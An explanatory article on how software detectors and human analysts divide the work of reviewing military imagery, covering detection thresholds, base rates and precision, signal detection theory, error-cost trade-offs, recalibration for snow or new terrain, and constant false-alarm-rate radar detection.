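# Human-machine teaming in military image review: detection thresholds, escalation and analyst reliability

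## How military image review works and what the machine contributes

Military image review means searching pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones for vehicles, ships, launchers, fresh earthworks, people and other things of military interest. Analysts once did all of this by eye. In the largest programmes, software now searches the images first and analysts check some of what it finds, which the military literature calls human-machine teaming. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), a report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists four elements of such a team: the human, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface, meaning the displays and other mechanisms through which they interact. Any of the four can fail, as when an analyst never opens an item that the software correctly flagged.

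### From sensor to report

Take a square of country fifty kilometres on a side, in which an army is looking for military vehicles. A satellite photographs it at half a metre per pixel. At that resolution a seven-metre tank is fourteen pixels long and the whole picture is 100,000 pixels wide, so software first cuts it into 10,000 tiles, each 500 metres across. (The square is imaginary, and so are the numbers attached to it below, which keep the arithmetic easy.)

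A detector, which older military writing calls automatic target recognition (ATR), then scans the tiles. It is software that gives each tile, or each candidate object in a tile, a score that rises the more it looks like a target. Every tile that scores above a preset threshold counts as a detection and goes into a queue. An analyst opens the item, looks at the surroundings, compares the tile with last week's picture of the same place if there is one, and confirms or rejects the detection. A second analyst or a supervisor may then check the finding before release. A report that may lead to a strike deserves a stricter check than a map update. The report then goes to its user, who may be a commander, a targeting staff or the keeper of a database. The user may see only a line such as "two armoured vehicles, probably tanks, north of the bridge". Without the score, the user can't tell whether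 the detection barely passed the threshold.

How much the analyst can check depends on the sensor. Optical images are ordinary photographs and easy to read, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night and can show which engines have been running, but cloud still blocks them. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works through cloud and in darkness. SAR images are hard for people to read because metal corners flare, tall buildings seem to lean towards the sensor, and a grainy speckle covers everything. An analyst who confirms a SAR detection may therefore be adding less independent evidence than one who confirms a photograph. Drone video covers far less ground than a satellite but shows movement, and an hour of it at thirty frames a second contains 108,000 images.

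Armed forces automated the first look at imagery mainly because there was too much for analysts to review. Before that, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a team working round the clock could exploit only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Delay was also a problem. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* points out that the situation on the ground is probably changing while analysts work through the footage, so even a careful review may be out of date. The most quoted figure is also the least reliable. The consultancy Deloitte relays a remark by a director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, that on current trends intelligence organisations could soon need more than eight million imagery analysts. That extrapolation makes sense only if somebody needs to look at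 everything, including fields and forests.

The US Department of Defense responded in 2017 with Project Maven, still the best-known deployment of this kind. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan describing its aim as "finding the juicy parts where there's activity" and labelling them. Three-person teams had done that work until then. With software making the first pass, analysts would "in theory" have more time to confirm findings. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave much the same reason in September 2021, when he announced that the Air Force had used automated target recognition in a live operation for the first time. The gain is uncertain because analysts also spend time on false detections, such as tractors.

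### Hits, misses and false positives

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tiles contain a military vehicle, and the detector flags 90 of those along with 495 tiles that contain none. Every tile then falls into one of four cells.

| | Target in the tile | No target in the tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (flagged) | 90 hits | 495 false positives | 585 |
| Score below the threshold (not flagged) | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,415 |
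| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a target that the detector fails to flag. A false positive is a detection where there is no target; older literature says "false alarm". Four ratios follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all tiles that contain a target: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- The hit rate is the share of targets that the detector flags: 90 in 100, or 90%.
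- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags: 495 in 9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged tiles that contain a real target: 90 in 585, or about 15%.

Newcomers often find the false-positive rate and precision confusing. With a false-positive rate of 5%, 85% of what reaches the analyst's queue is still wrong, because empty tiles outnumber tiles with vehicles by 99 to 1. In a quieter square with ten vehicles, the same detector, with the same detection and false-positive rates, will find nine of them and produce roughly 500 false positives, for a precision under 2%. Precision therefore depends on where the detector is used, and a buyer should ask where a quoted figure was measured. Defense One (2021) urged caution about models for detecting rare events because intelligence work so often deals with them.

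Plain accuracy, the share of all tiles classified correctly, is misleading here. The detector in the example scores about 95%, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99%.

### Present, identified, hostile

So far "target" has meant a military vehicle, and a hit has meant that the tile contains one. A decision to attack needs more than a hit, because someone has to judge separately that an object is there, that it is of a certain kind, and that it is hostile or that the law permits an attack on it. The word "target" makes it easy to treat these judgements as one.

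Whether an object is present is the judgement that can most nearly be made from the image alone. Identifying the object's type also depends on the images the software was trained on. Defense One gives the example of a model that learned to detect planes only from pictures of commercial airliners and so cannot classify a MiG-29 fighter. Such a model might well draw a box around the fighter correctly, but it has no label for it, and a classifier that has to pick from the labels it knows will pick a wrong one.

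Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72 tanks, so a detector can identify the model correctly without establishing whether the tank is hostile. The legal test requires more than knowing whose it is. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A camera records an object's location and much about its nature, but evidence of purpose and use mostly comes from other sources, such as intercepted communications, a pattern of movements over weeks, or knowledge of where one's own units are. Identification settles less when the target is a person, because the law forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered or lies wounded, even though he is still a soldier.

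None of this shows up in the four cells above. If friendly troops had captured ten of the 90 detected vehicles a month earlier, the hit rate would still be 90%.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the Israeli attack on the Al-Samouni house in Gaza followed a misreading of a drone image, in which men carrying firewood appeared to be carrying rockets. The reviewers were right that men were present, but they misidentified what the men were carrying and so concluded that they were hostile. The error was human, though the limits of the image made it possible. Human review does not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

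Maven has moved along the same chain. In a Carnegie Endowment interview with Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the programme, the interviewer says it went from classifying objects in drone footage to picking out a potential hostile actor or potential civilian in live video. More training images will improve the classification but help much less with judging who is hostile, because much of the evidence for that is not in the image.

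### Who looks at what

There are three common ways to divide the work. In the one that sounds most cautious, the machine flags tiles and the human makes every decision. In the example, analysts open the 585 flagged tiles, and nobody opens the other 9,415, which contain ten vehicles. The analysts decide only about the flagged tiles, while whoever set the detector's threshold decided to ignore the rest. An army that wants a human decision on every tile has to have people open all 10,000, with the detector's boxes as hints, and loses most of the labour saving.

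Alternatively, the machine can handle the clear cases and escalate the rest, using two thresholds. It drops tiles that score below the lower threshold and adds tiles that score above the upper one to the report without review. Tiles that score in between, in the review band, go to an analyst. Analysts can then spend their limited attention on contested images, where the machine is uncertain or where models or people disagree. However, no human reviews the machine's confident mistakes. That may be tolerable for a map of parked vehicles, but not for judging whether a vehicle is hostile, because a high score for "vehicle" doesn't show who owns it.

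In another arrangement, the machine reports everything and people audit a sample afterwards. Audits take little analyst time and can expose patterns of error, such as a detector that repeatedly mistakes combine harvesters for armoured vehicles. However, wrong reports reach their users before the audit takes place. This arrangement therefore suits work in which errors are easy to withdraw, such as counting the ships in a harbour over a year, but is very poorly suited to targeting.

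Real systems can mix all three, and each relies on the person checking the machine's output independently. Automation bias (accepting that output without enough independent checking) undermines this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) observes that researchers have seldom studied this bias in military settings.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

The most cited general account of how to divide work between people and machines for different tasks comes from Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Officers will recognise the similarity to the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Prediction, in the statistical sense used here, means filling in missing information from the information one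 has. Scoring a tile is prediction because the pixels are known but whether they show a vehicle is not. Judgement means specifying payoffs, such as how valuable it is to find a tank and how harmful it is to report one by mistake.

The argument then draws on a familiar idea from economics, that people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction, so armed forces will use much more of it, and the good data and sound judgement that go with it become more valuable. In the example, the detector makes 10,000 predictions in one pass and leaves analysts with 585 questions to answer.

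Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge, however, that if people can state in advance what should happen in each case, a single judgement can cover any number of predictions and the machine can proceed alone. A detection threshold is such a judgement. Whoever sets it decides, for all 10,000 tiles at once, how many false positives to accept for each vehicle found. This works for judging whether a vehicle is present, but not whether it is hostile, because what matters to that question differs from case to case.

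Crossing the supply of data with the difficulty of judgement gives their four-way table:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Automation advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| Difficult judgement | Human-machine teaming (intelligence, planning) | Human advantage (strategy, command) |

In intelligence work, sensors produce masses of data, but the meaning of that data is disputable and shifts with the mission, so people can use the machine only if they "exercise a lot of effort to guide and audit AI performance". False positives do the most harm when a weapon has a clear instruction but poor data, because it may fire on noncombatants or its own side.

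*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the journal version, makes the same case at length and stresses that quality data and clear judgement may both be lacking in war. In a passage that the trade site OODA Loop reprints, Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect of AI on decision-making "indeterminate" and say that organisations will make more predictions without necessarily performing better. They reason from economics and military history. The 2020 essay contains no hit rate or false-positive rate for any image detector. Its table is useful for sorting tasks, but it does not show how good a detector must be before an army stops checking each result.

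Image review moves between the four cells, so the sorting is less neat than they suggest. When a satellite photographs an airfield every morning, there are thousands of earlier pictures and the question hardly changes. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a later article by Lindsay, argues that fielded military systems succeed under similar conditions, where an organisation has built settled routines around a stable problem. If snow falls, or the enemy brings up a vehicle nobody has photographed, data on the new scene are sparse. The same detector is then in the right-hand column, although its software has not changed and the screen may show no warning. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to cause such shifts on purpose, because a machine that is good at one problem gives them a strong reason to change it.

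A more serious objection is that the scheme assumes judgement stays with people. Lindsay himself asked, in a Georgia Tech release on the journal article, whether there are components of judgement that machines cannot take over. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents built on large language models are already taking over interpretation. Armed forces want such agents for fusing data because they show initiative and interpret what they find, but according to the paper, those same features make human judgement ineffectual in that part of the process. In image review, an agent might choose which tiles to reopen, pull in the signals reports and draft the sentence "missile unit, probably preparing to move". The analyst who approves that sentence is judging the agent's conclusion, possibly without having judged the image herself.

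The best reply is that the table shows where judgement is needed, but not whether anyone exercises it. On Goldfarb and Lindsay's own terms, it is a mistake to give interpretation to an agent when the judgement is difficult. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, still maintains that military AI is making people more important. The table is still sound on this reading, but the danger remains, because prediction and judgement can be economic complements without the judgement staying in human hands. An army has to keep it there through what it sends to the analyst, what she sees when she opens it and how long she has to look.

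## Setting the detection threshold

What reaches an analyst depends first on where the army sets the detection threshold. The standard way to reason about thresholds is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar sets and human observers. It explains why no single number describes how good a detector is, and it shows where to put the threshold once someone has decided how bad each kind of error is.

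### Two overlapping distributions

Most tiles without a vehicle score low, but some score higher because they contain things that resemble vehicles. *SIS-AOP*, a Sandia National Laboratories briefing on a radar detector (Erteza, 2021), lists buildings, bushes, dirt mounds and rock edges. Most tiles with a vehicle score high, but a tank under trees may score no higher than a shed. A plot of all the scores therefore has two overlapping humps, a large one for non-targets and a small one for targets.

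In the simplest version of the theory, both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. If the non-target curve is centred at 0 and its standard deviation is the unit, the target curve is centred at d′ ("d-prime"), the detector's sensitivity. With d′ = 3, an average vehicle scores three standard deviations above an average empty tile.

The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate is the share of the target curve to the right of the line, and the false-positive rate is the share of the non-target curve to the right of it. Moving the line left finds more vehicles but also flags more empty tiles. Only a larger d′, from better software or better pictures, reduces both kinds of error at once.

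Testers can work out d′ from two measured rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a baggage-screening aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-positive rate, which gives 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The detector in the earlier four-cell table, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate, has a value of about 2.9.

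The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. It runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that does no better than chance has a straight diagonal between those corners, and a higher d′ bows the curve towards the top left, where hits are many and false positives few. Changing the threshold moves the detector along the curve set by its d′. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random non-target, which is 98% for d′ = 3.

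People also have a threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion. It is how much evidence someone wants before calling a thing a target. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army tests in which soldiers and civilian analysts marked vehicles in simulated infrared scenes and stated their confidence in each mark. The observers differed much less in sensitivity than in threshold. Counting only the marks they called 100% certain, some performed about the same as others did with all their marks counted, including those they had no confidence in. An analyst who finds more vehicles than her neighbour may simply have a lower threshold and also be raising more false alarms.

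### One detector, many accuracies

Suppose the army now searches ten squares like the one described earlier, 25,000 square kilometres in all, every day. That makes 100,000 tiles. If 100 of them contain a vehicle, the base rate is 0.1%. With d′ = 3, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | False positives a day | Precision | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
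| 1.36 | 95% | 8.8% | about 8,760 | 1.1% | 91.2% |
| 2.16 | 80% | 1.5% | about 1,545 | 4.9% | 98.4% |
| 3.00 | 50% | 0.14% | about 135 | 27% | 99.8% |

The software is the same in every row, so a supplier could truthfully advertise both a 95% hit rate and 99.8% accuracy, even though no single threshold produces both. Accuracy rises as the detector finds fewer vehicles.

As in the single square, the low base rate reduces precision. Before the detector runs, the odds that a tile contains a vehicle are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. At the lowest threshold that factor is about 11, so the odds improve to 1 to 92. The flag makes a vehicle much more likely, but the tile still probably doesn't contain one. For half of all flags to be real at an 80% hit rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%, which requires a d′ of 4.

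Zhou's screening aid shows how much a higher base rate improves precision. In that experiment, 30 of every 100 bags contained a forbidden item. The aid flagged 27 of them along with seven harmless bags, for a precision of 79%. The aid would flag 90 vehicles and 9,990 empty tiles if it had the same two error rates on the army's 100,000 tiles, for a precision of 0.9%.

Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, report the same effect in a civilian service that searches satellite radar images for waves travelling beneath the sea surface. Its detector's precision was 79% on a test set in which half the scenes contained a wave, but 19% in operation, where about one scene in twenty does. The change in base rate alone would reduce precision to about 17%, which is enough to explain the drop. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to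 0.8 cut false positives from 26,472 to 6,193 and increased precision to 46%, but reduced the hit rate from 96% to 82%.

AUC can hide low precision because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The detector in the example has an AUC of 98% but a precision of 1.1% at the lowest threshold. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in drone surveys. Over the full test area, ground control markers and other objects scored as mines, which lowered average precision (precision averaged over the range of hit rates) while AUC stayed high. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) therefore counts how many non-target pixels rank above each mine's highest-ranked pixel.

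All the figures in the example depend on the assumed bell shape, especially those in the bottom row, where only the far tail of the non-target curve crosses the threshold. If non-target scores were spread 20% more widely, the 135 false positives would become about 620. Real data often do not fit the textbook model. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) noted in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* that background brightness in high-resolution radar images typically does not follow a normal curve. Silk could fit his observers' results only after letting the two curves have different widths.

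### Why military tests count by the square kilometre

A false-positive rate requires a count of non-targets, and a wide view of open country has no natural one. Silk encountered this problem with human observers. Nobody can know how many bushes a soldier looked at and correctly dismissed, so the number of false alarms cannot be converted into a probability. Dividing the image into tiles provides a count, but the rate then depends on the size of the tile. If the army cut each tile into four, the same 1,545 false positives would fall among nearly 400,000 non-targets. The false-positive rate would drop from 1.5% to 0.4%, but the analysts' queue would be the same length.

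Military tests therefore often count false positives per square kilometre, which a planner can multiply by the search area to estimate the total. The three thresholds in the example give rates of about 0.35, 0.06 and 0.005.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested a Lincoln Laboratory radar system on 1,528 images of military vehicles and about 30 square kilometres of background. A coarse first stage kept 95% of the vehicles, with 30 false alarms per square kilometre. A second stage examined features such as size and texture, which left 90% of the vehicles and about one false alarm per square kilometre. A third compared the remaining detections with stored templates of known vehicles, which left 80% of the vehicles and about 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. Raising a single threshold would not have removed so many false alarms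 for the same loss of vehicles, because each stage added new information.

The last of those densities rests on three false alarms in a test covering 30 square kilometres, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3 per square kilometre. According to the article, one Global Hawk drone would image 140,000 square kilometres a day, which at those densities would produce roughly 3,000 to 40,000 false alarms. That range is too wide to show how many analysts the drone would need.

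*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, distinguishes the number of false detections per frame from their total area as a share of the image. Scattered tiny false positives add little to the area measure, although an analyst may have to look at each one. Designers can also derive how strict the test on each pixel must be from the probability of a false alarm that the user will accept for the whole region, as in the ship-search method in *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025).

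### Putting a price on a miss

The ROC curve lists the available trades but doesn't rank them. Ranking them takes two costs, one for a false positive and one for a miss. (Count correct decisions as free.) Consider a tile with score x. Flagging it is the cheaper bet when

P(target given x) × cost of a miss > P(non-target given x) × cost of a false positive

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the tile holds a target are the odds before the scan, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the non-target curve. Rearranging gives the rule:

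Flag when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

With two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x − d′²/2), which here is exp(3x − 4.5). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the right-hand side is 999/1,000, or almost 1, because the rarity of vehicles and the harm of missing one nearly cancel out. The best threshold is then 1.5, where the curves cross. The detector finds 93 of the 100 vehicles and produces about 6,670 false positives. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the right-hand side is about 10 and the threshold rises to 2.27. The detector then finds 77 vehicles and produces about 1,170 false positives.

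If missing a vehicle is 1,000 times as bad as flagging an empty tile, the army should flag any tile with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of holding a vehicle. A sensible threshold can therefore fill the review queue with tiles that are each almost certainly empty.

How large the ratio should be depends on what a detection triggers. An automatic second pass by a sensor costs little. An analyst's look uses up time that somebody could have spent on another tile, and a false strike nomination may kill people. The ratios in this table are illustrative:

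| What a detection triggers | Cost of a miss, in false positives | Threshold | Vehicles found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sensor pass | 1,000 | 1.50 | 93 | about 6,670 |
| An analyst's look | 100 | 2.27 | 77 | about 1,170 |
| A strike nomination | 1 | 3.80 | 21 | about 7 |

Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for a further check. Even in the last row, a quarter of the nominations are wrong, and that figure does not account for whether the vehicle is hostile.

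A miss also matters less if there will be another chance to detect the target. Pinelo and colleagues put precision first because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days and each new version of the detector rescans the whole archive. A wave missed today may well be found later, whereas a missile launcher may have driven off by the next pass. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system for monitoring war damage that instead favours finding burnt areas quickly and accepts false positives from the scars of older fires.

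### Who chooses the ratio

The ratio of false positives to missed detections is often a by-product of a software setting. The wave service began with a low threshold because its builders needed training examples and did not want to miss any. Later it had plenty of examples but too little expert time, so false positives became the more serious error. Somebody then had to notice that the right ratio had changed.

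Benchmark papers often use the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. In the running example, F1 peaks at a threshold of about 3.35, where the detector finds 36 of the 100 vehicles and produces 40 false positives. That threshold is right only if a miss is about four times as bad as a false positive. An army would presumably consider a miss worse than that, since a false positive only requires an analyst to look at the detection. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines, states that field use requires a threshold based on the risk of the application rather than on the best F1.

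The people affected by the threshold would disagree about where to set it. False positives take up analysts' time, while misses endanger the unit down the road. Soldiers in contact are harmed by both, since a false target, as Silk points out, uses up response time and ammunition and may give away their position. An engineer can calculate the trade-off curve but has no special standing to choose a point on it. A commander who answers for both kinds of error should make that choice, and she should see the options as vehicles missed and tiles to review, not as scores between 0 and 1.

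She may well object that the question has no answer, because wasted minutes and dead soldiers do not belong on one scale and a figure such as 1,000 to 1 gives false precision to a moral and tactical judgement.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false positive, even if nobody states it. Solving the formula for that ratio shows that a 95% hit rate in the example makes sense only if a miss is about 1,540 times as bad as a false positive. An 80% hit rate implies a ratio of about 140, and 50% implies about 11. A commander who insists on 80% has accepted a ratio of about 140, even if they refuse to discuss it. The ratio also gives the number of false positives added for each extra vehicle found by lowering the threshold slightly, which is about 1,540 at the 95% setting.

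That reply is right that nobody can avoid the trade-off, but the implied ratio does not necessarily reflect what anyone values. If the number of vehicles fell to ten, the same 80% hit rate would imply a ratio of about 1,390, even though the commander's priorities had not changed. The formula also weights all misses equally, whether the missed vehicle is a lorry or a launcher, and all false positives equally, whether they come first in the day or six-thousandth. Later false positives are worse because, once the queue is longer than analysts can clear, each extra one may keep them from reaching a real vehicle and so cause a miss.

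The ratio therefore makes more sense as a check than as the starting point. Pinelo and colleagues set a minimum hit rate of 80% and made precision as high as they could while meeting it. An army could do the same, or start from the number of tiles its analysts can open in a day. It should then work out the implied ratio and ask whether the commander would defend it. When one score is used to decide on several actions with very different consequences, each action needs its own threshold.

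### What detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

Published results give only a rough idea of what an army could expect, because test sets rarely resemble its daily imagery. In the study closest to the military task, *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast detector (YOLOv11s) on 1,700 drone images containing about 4,100 labelled tanks, artillery pieces, soldiers and other military objects. Precision ranged from 62% to 75% and the hit rate from 56% to 67%, with the worst results in simulated haze and blur. The team also simulated the thermal and night images by recolouring ordinary photographs, so the "thermal" images contain no information about heat.

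Those images contain more than two objects each on average, which inflates precision. The reported figures imply very roughly one false positive for every two images. If empty tiles produced false positives at even a tenth of that rate, the army in the example would get about 5,000 false positives a day from a detector that also misses at least a third of the targets.

Ships on open water are easier to detect. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026), in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, report an F1 of 85.7% on a public set of radar images with pixels of half a metre to three metres, and 79.6% on a small private set with ten-metre pixels. Scores also depend on how a correct answer is defined. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested software that matches ships between two images,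 some of it on board a satellite. Precision and hit rate both exceeded 80% for all but one pair of images under one definition, but both were lower under a stricter one, especially in crowded anchorages where similar vessels lie side by side.

General-purpose detectors that search for any object the user names have done much worse on aerial images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), no model reached an F1 above 28%. One model, OWLv2, produced 2.2 false positives for every true detection. Others made fewer detections and missed more objects.

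The wave service, unusually, published both the performance it expected from its improved detector and the performance it then got. On a sealed test set with a realistic base rate, the detector had a precision of 93% at a hit rate of at least 80%. On live data, precision was 79% and the hit rate was 67%. AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.933, so the detector was worse at separating waves from everything else on live data, and changing the threshold would not have fixed this. The detector in the running example, with an AUC of 0.98, would be good by this standard.

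The most impressive figures in the radar literature, around 99%, measure how often software names a vehicle correctly, not how well it detects one. They come from MSTAR, a 1990s collection of images of ten military vehicles. Every image contains a vehicle, so the test cannot reveal false positives on empty ground. A high score on familiar ground also does not carry over to new ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network named 96.8% correctly in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones.

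## Adjusting the threshold to local conditions

A threshold suits the place and season it was set in. If the army moves the detector from desert to farmland, or the first snow falls, the score curves may shift. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises earlier attempts at adapting detectors for treating such a shift as one thing when it has several causes. The causes matter to an army because they call for different remedies.

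| What changes | What happens to the scores | Remedy | What the army must collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background looks more target-like | Non-targets score higher | Raise the threshold and accept fewer hits | Local tiles, nearly all of them empty |
| Targets become rarer or commoner | Each curve keeps its place, but the mix changes | Correct the probabilities for the new base rate | An estimate of the new base rate |
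| Targets themselves look different | Targets score lower, or unpredictably | Retrain the detector or withdraw it | Local images of targets |

All of this can happen in the same week. An offensive in January may bring snow, more vehicles and a coat of white paint.

### When the background looks more target-like

Suppose it snows on the army's ten squares. Drifts and patches of bare earth now look a little more like vehicles, so empty tiles score half a standard deviation higher on average, while vehicles score as before. At the old threshold of 2.16, false positives rise from about 1,545 to 4,860 a day. Raising the threshold to 2.66 restores the old false-positive rate, but the detector finds only about 63 of the 100 vehicles.

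| Conditions and threshold | Vehicles found | False positives a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snow, 2.16 | 80 | about 1,545 | 4.9% |
| Snow, 2.16 (unchanged) | 80 | about 4,860 | 1.6% |
| Snow, 2.54 (same price for a miss) | 68 | about 2,065 | 3.2% |
| Snow, 2.66 (old false-positive rate) | 63 | about 1,545 | 3.9% |

The snow has reduced d′ from 3 to 2.5, and no threshold can undo that. The army can only choose how to share the loss between extra work and missed vehicles. The row for 2.54 comes from the cost formula, with a miss still counting as about 140 false positives. By that measure, going all the way back to the old false-positive rate is an overcorrection. (If the snow had raised the scores of vehicles and empty tiles equally, d′ would still be 3 and a threshold of 2.66 would restore the old performance exactly.)

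An army can make this adjustment with almost no labelled images. Nearly every tile is empty, so a threshold that flags the top 1.6% of each day's tiles will keep the false-positive rate close to its old value. But a real influx of vehicles also lengthens the queue. About 4,300 vehicles in the ten squares would produce as many flags as the snow did, and the rule would raise the threshold just as they arrived. An analyst can find out which caused the extra flags by opening a hundred flagged tiles at random. One or two will contain a vehicle if the cause is snow, and about seventy if it is an influx of vehicles.

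Published figures from before and after a local recalibration are rare. One set comes from San Jose, California, which began a trial of Flock Safety's acoustic gunshot detector in February 2023. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports that the detector sent police 123 alerts in the first four months, of which 50% were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false positives, such as fireworks and backfiring cars. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81% of alerts were confirmed gunfire, 7% were false and 12% remained undetermined.

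That is a large gain in precision, but these figures are all shares of alerts, so they don't measure how many gunshots the system missed. Raising a threshold would produce the same improvement while missing more shootings, as it does in the snow. The mix of sounds may also have changed between the two periods, and nobody kept the old settings running alongside the new ones for comparison.

### Constant false-alarm rate detection in radar

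Radar engineers automated local adjustment decades before neural networks. MathWorks' *Constant False-Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detectors*, a guide from a software company, shows why they needed to. With a fixed threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, doubling the variance of the noise raises the rate to 1.44%. A constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector avoids this by computing a separate threshold for each cell of the radar image from the cells around it. The commonest version, cell averaging, works as follows:

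1. Pick the cell to test, and ignore the cells directly beside it (guard cells), because a target's echo can spill into them.
2. Average the power in N cells just beyond the guard cells. This is the estimate of local clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from ground, waves or rain.
3. Multiply the average by a factor α to get the threshold.
4. Declare a detection if the tested cell exceeds the threshold, then move to the next cell.

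The factor, in the form given in *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), is

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

where P is the wanted false-positive rate per cell. For N = 16 and P = 0.0001, α is about 12.5. If the sixteen neighbours average 2 units of power, the threshold is 25, and a cell with a power of 40 counts as a detection. Over rougher ground, where the neighbours average 6, the threshold is 75 and the same cell does not.

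The formula assumes that clutter power follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a cell exceeds a level T is exp(−T/μ), where μ is the mean. Because the threshold is a multiple of a random average, the false-positive rate must account for every value that average could take. The result is (1 + α/N)^(−N), which Weinberg (2017) derives in slightly different notation in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*. This rate does not depend on μ, so it stays constant whether the clutter is strong or weak. If the mean were known exactly, a factor of 9.2 would be enough. Estimating it from sixteen cells raises the threshold by about a third.

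The false-alarm rate P applies to each cell. A tile 500 metres across contains a million half-metre cells, so a rate of 0.0001 means about 100 false crossings in every empty tile. CFAR therefore works best as a first stage, followed by stages that remove most of what it finds.

The method also assumes that the neighbouring cells have the same average clutter as the tested cell and contain no targets. At a coastline the averages differ. If a cell on land has eight neighbours on land and eight at sea, and land echoes are ten times as strong as sea echoes, the sea cells lower the average and the false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.55%. For a boat just offshore, the land cells raise the threshold, so the boat has to be about five and a half times as bright as one in open water to be detected. *Enhancing, Refining, and Fusing* (2025), a ship-detection paper, describes the usual precaution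 of separating sea from land before applying CFAR, though its own method replaces these steps with a neural network.

Clustered targets hide one another because the detector counts the echoes of nearby targets as clutter when it tests each one. With sixteen neighbours and a factor of 12.5, two other equally bright vehicles among the neighbours raise the threshold to more than one and a half times the brightness of the vehicle under test. The detector therefore misses that vehicle however bright the three are, so a column of parked vehicles may go undetected.

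Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, proposed sorting the neighbouring cells by power and using one value, about three quarters of the way up, instead of the average, so that a few bright neighbours hardly affect the threshold. In MathWorks' simulation of a weak target near a strong one, cell averaging never detected the weak target, while the sorted version detected it 58% of the time. The sorted version is slightly less sensitive over uniform clutter. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), a survey, explains that averaging each side of the cell separately and using the larger average helps at clutter edges but hurts when there are strong echoes nearby. Using the smaller average has the opposite effects. In the simulations in *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025), every method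 generally detected less as the number of targets grew.

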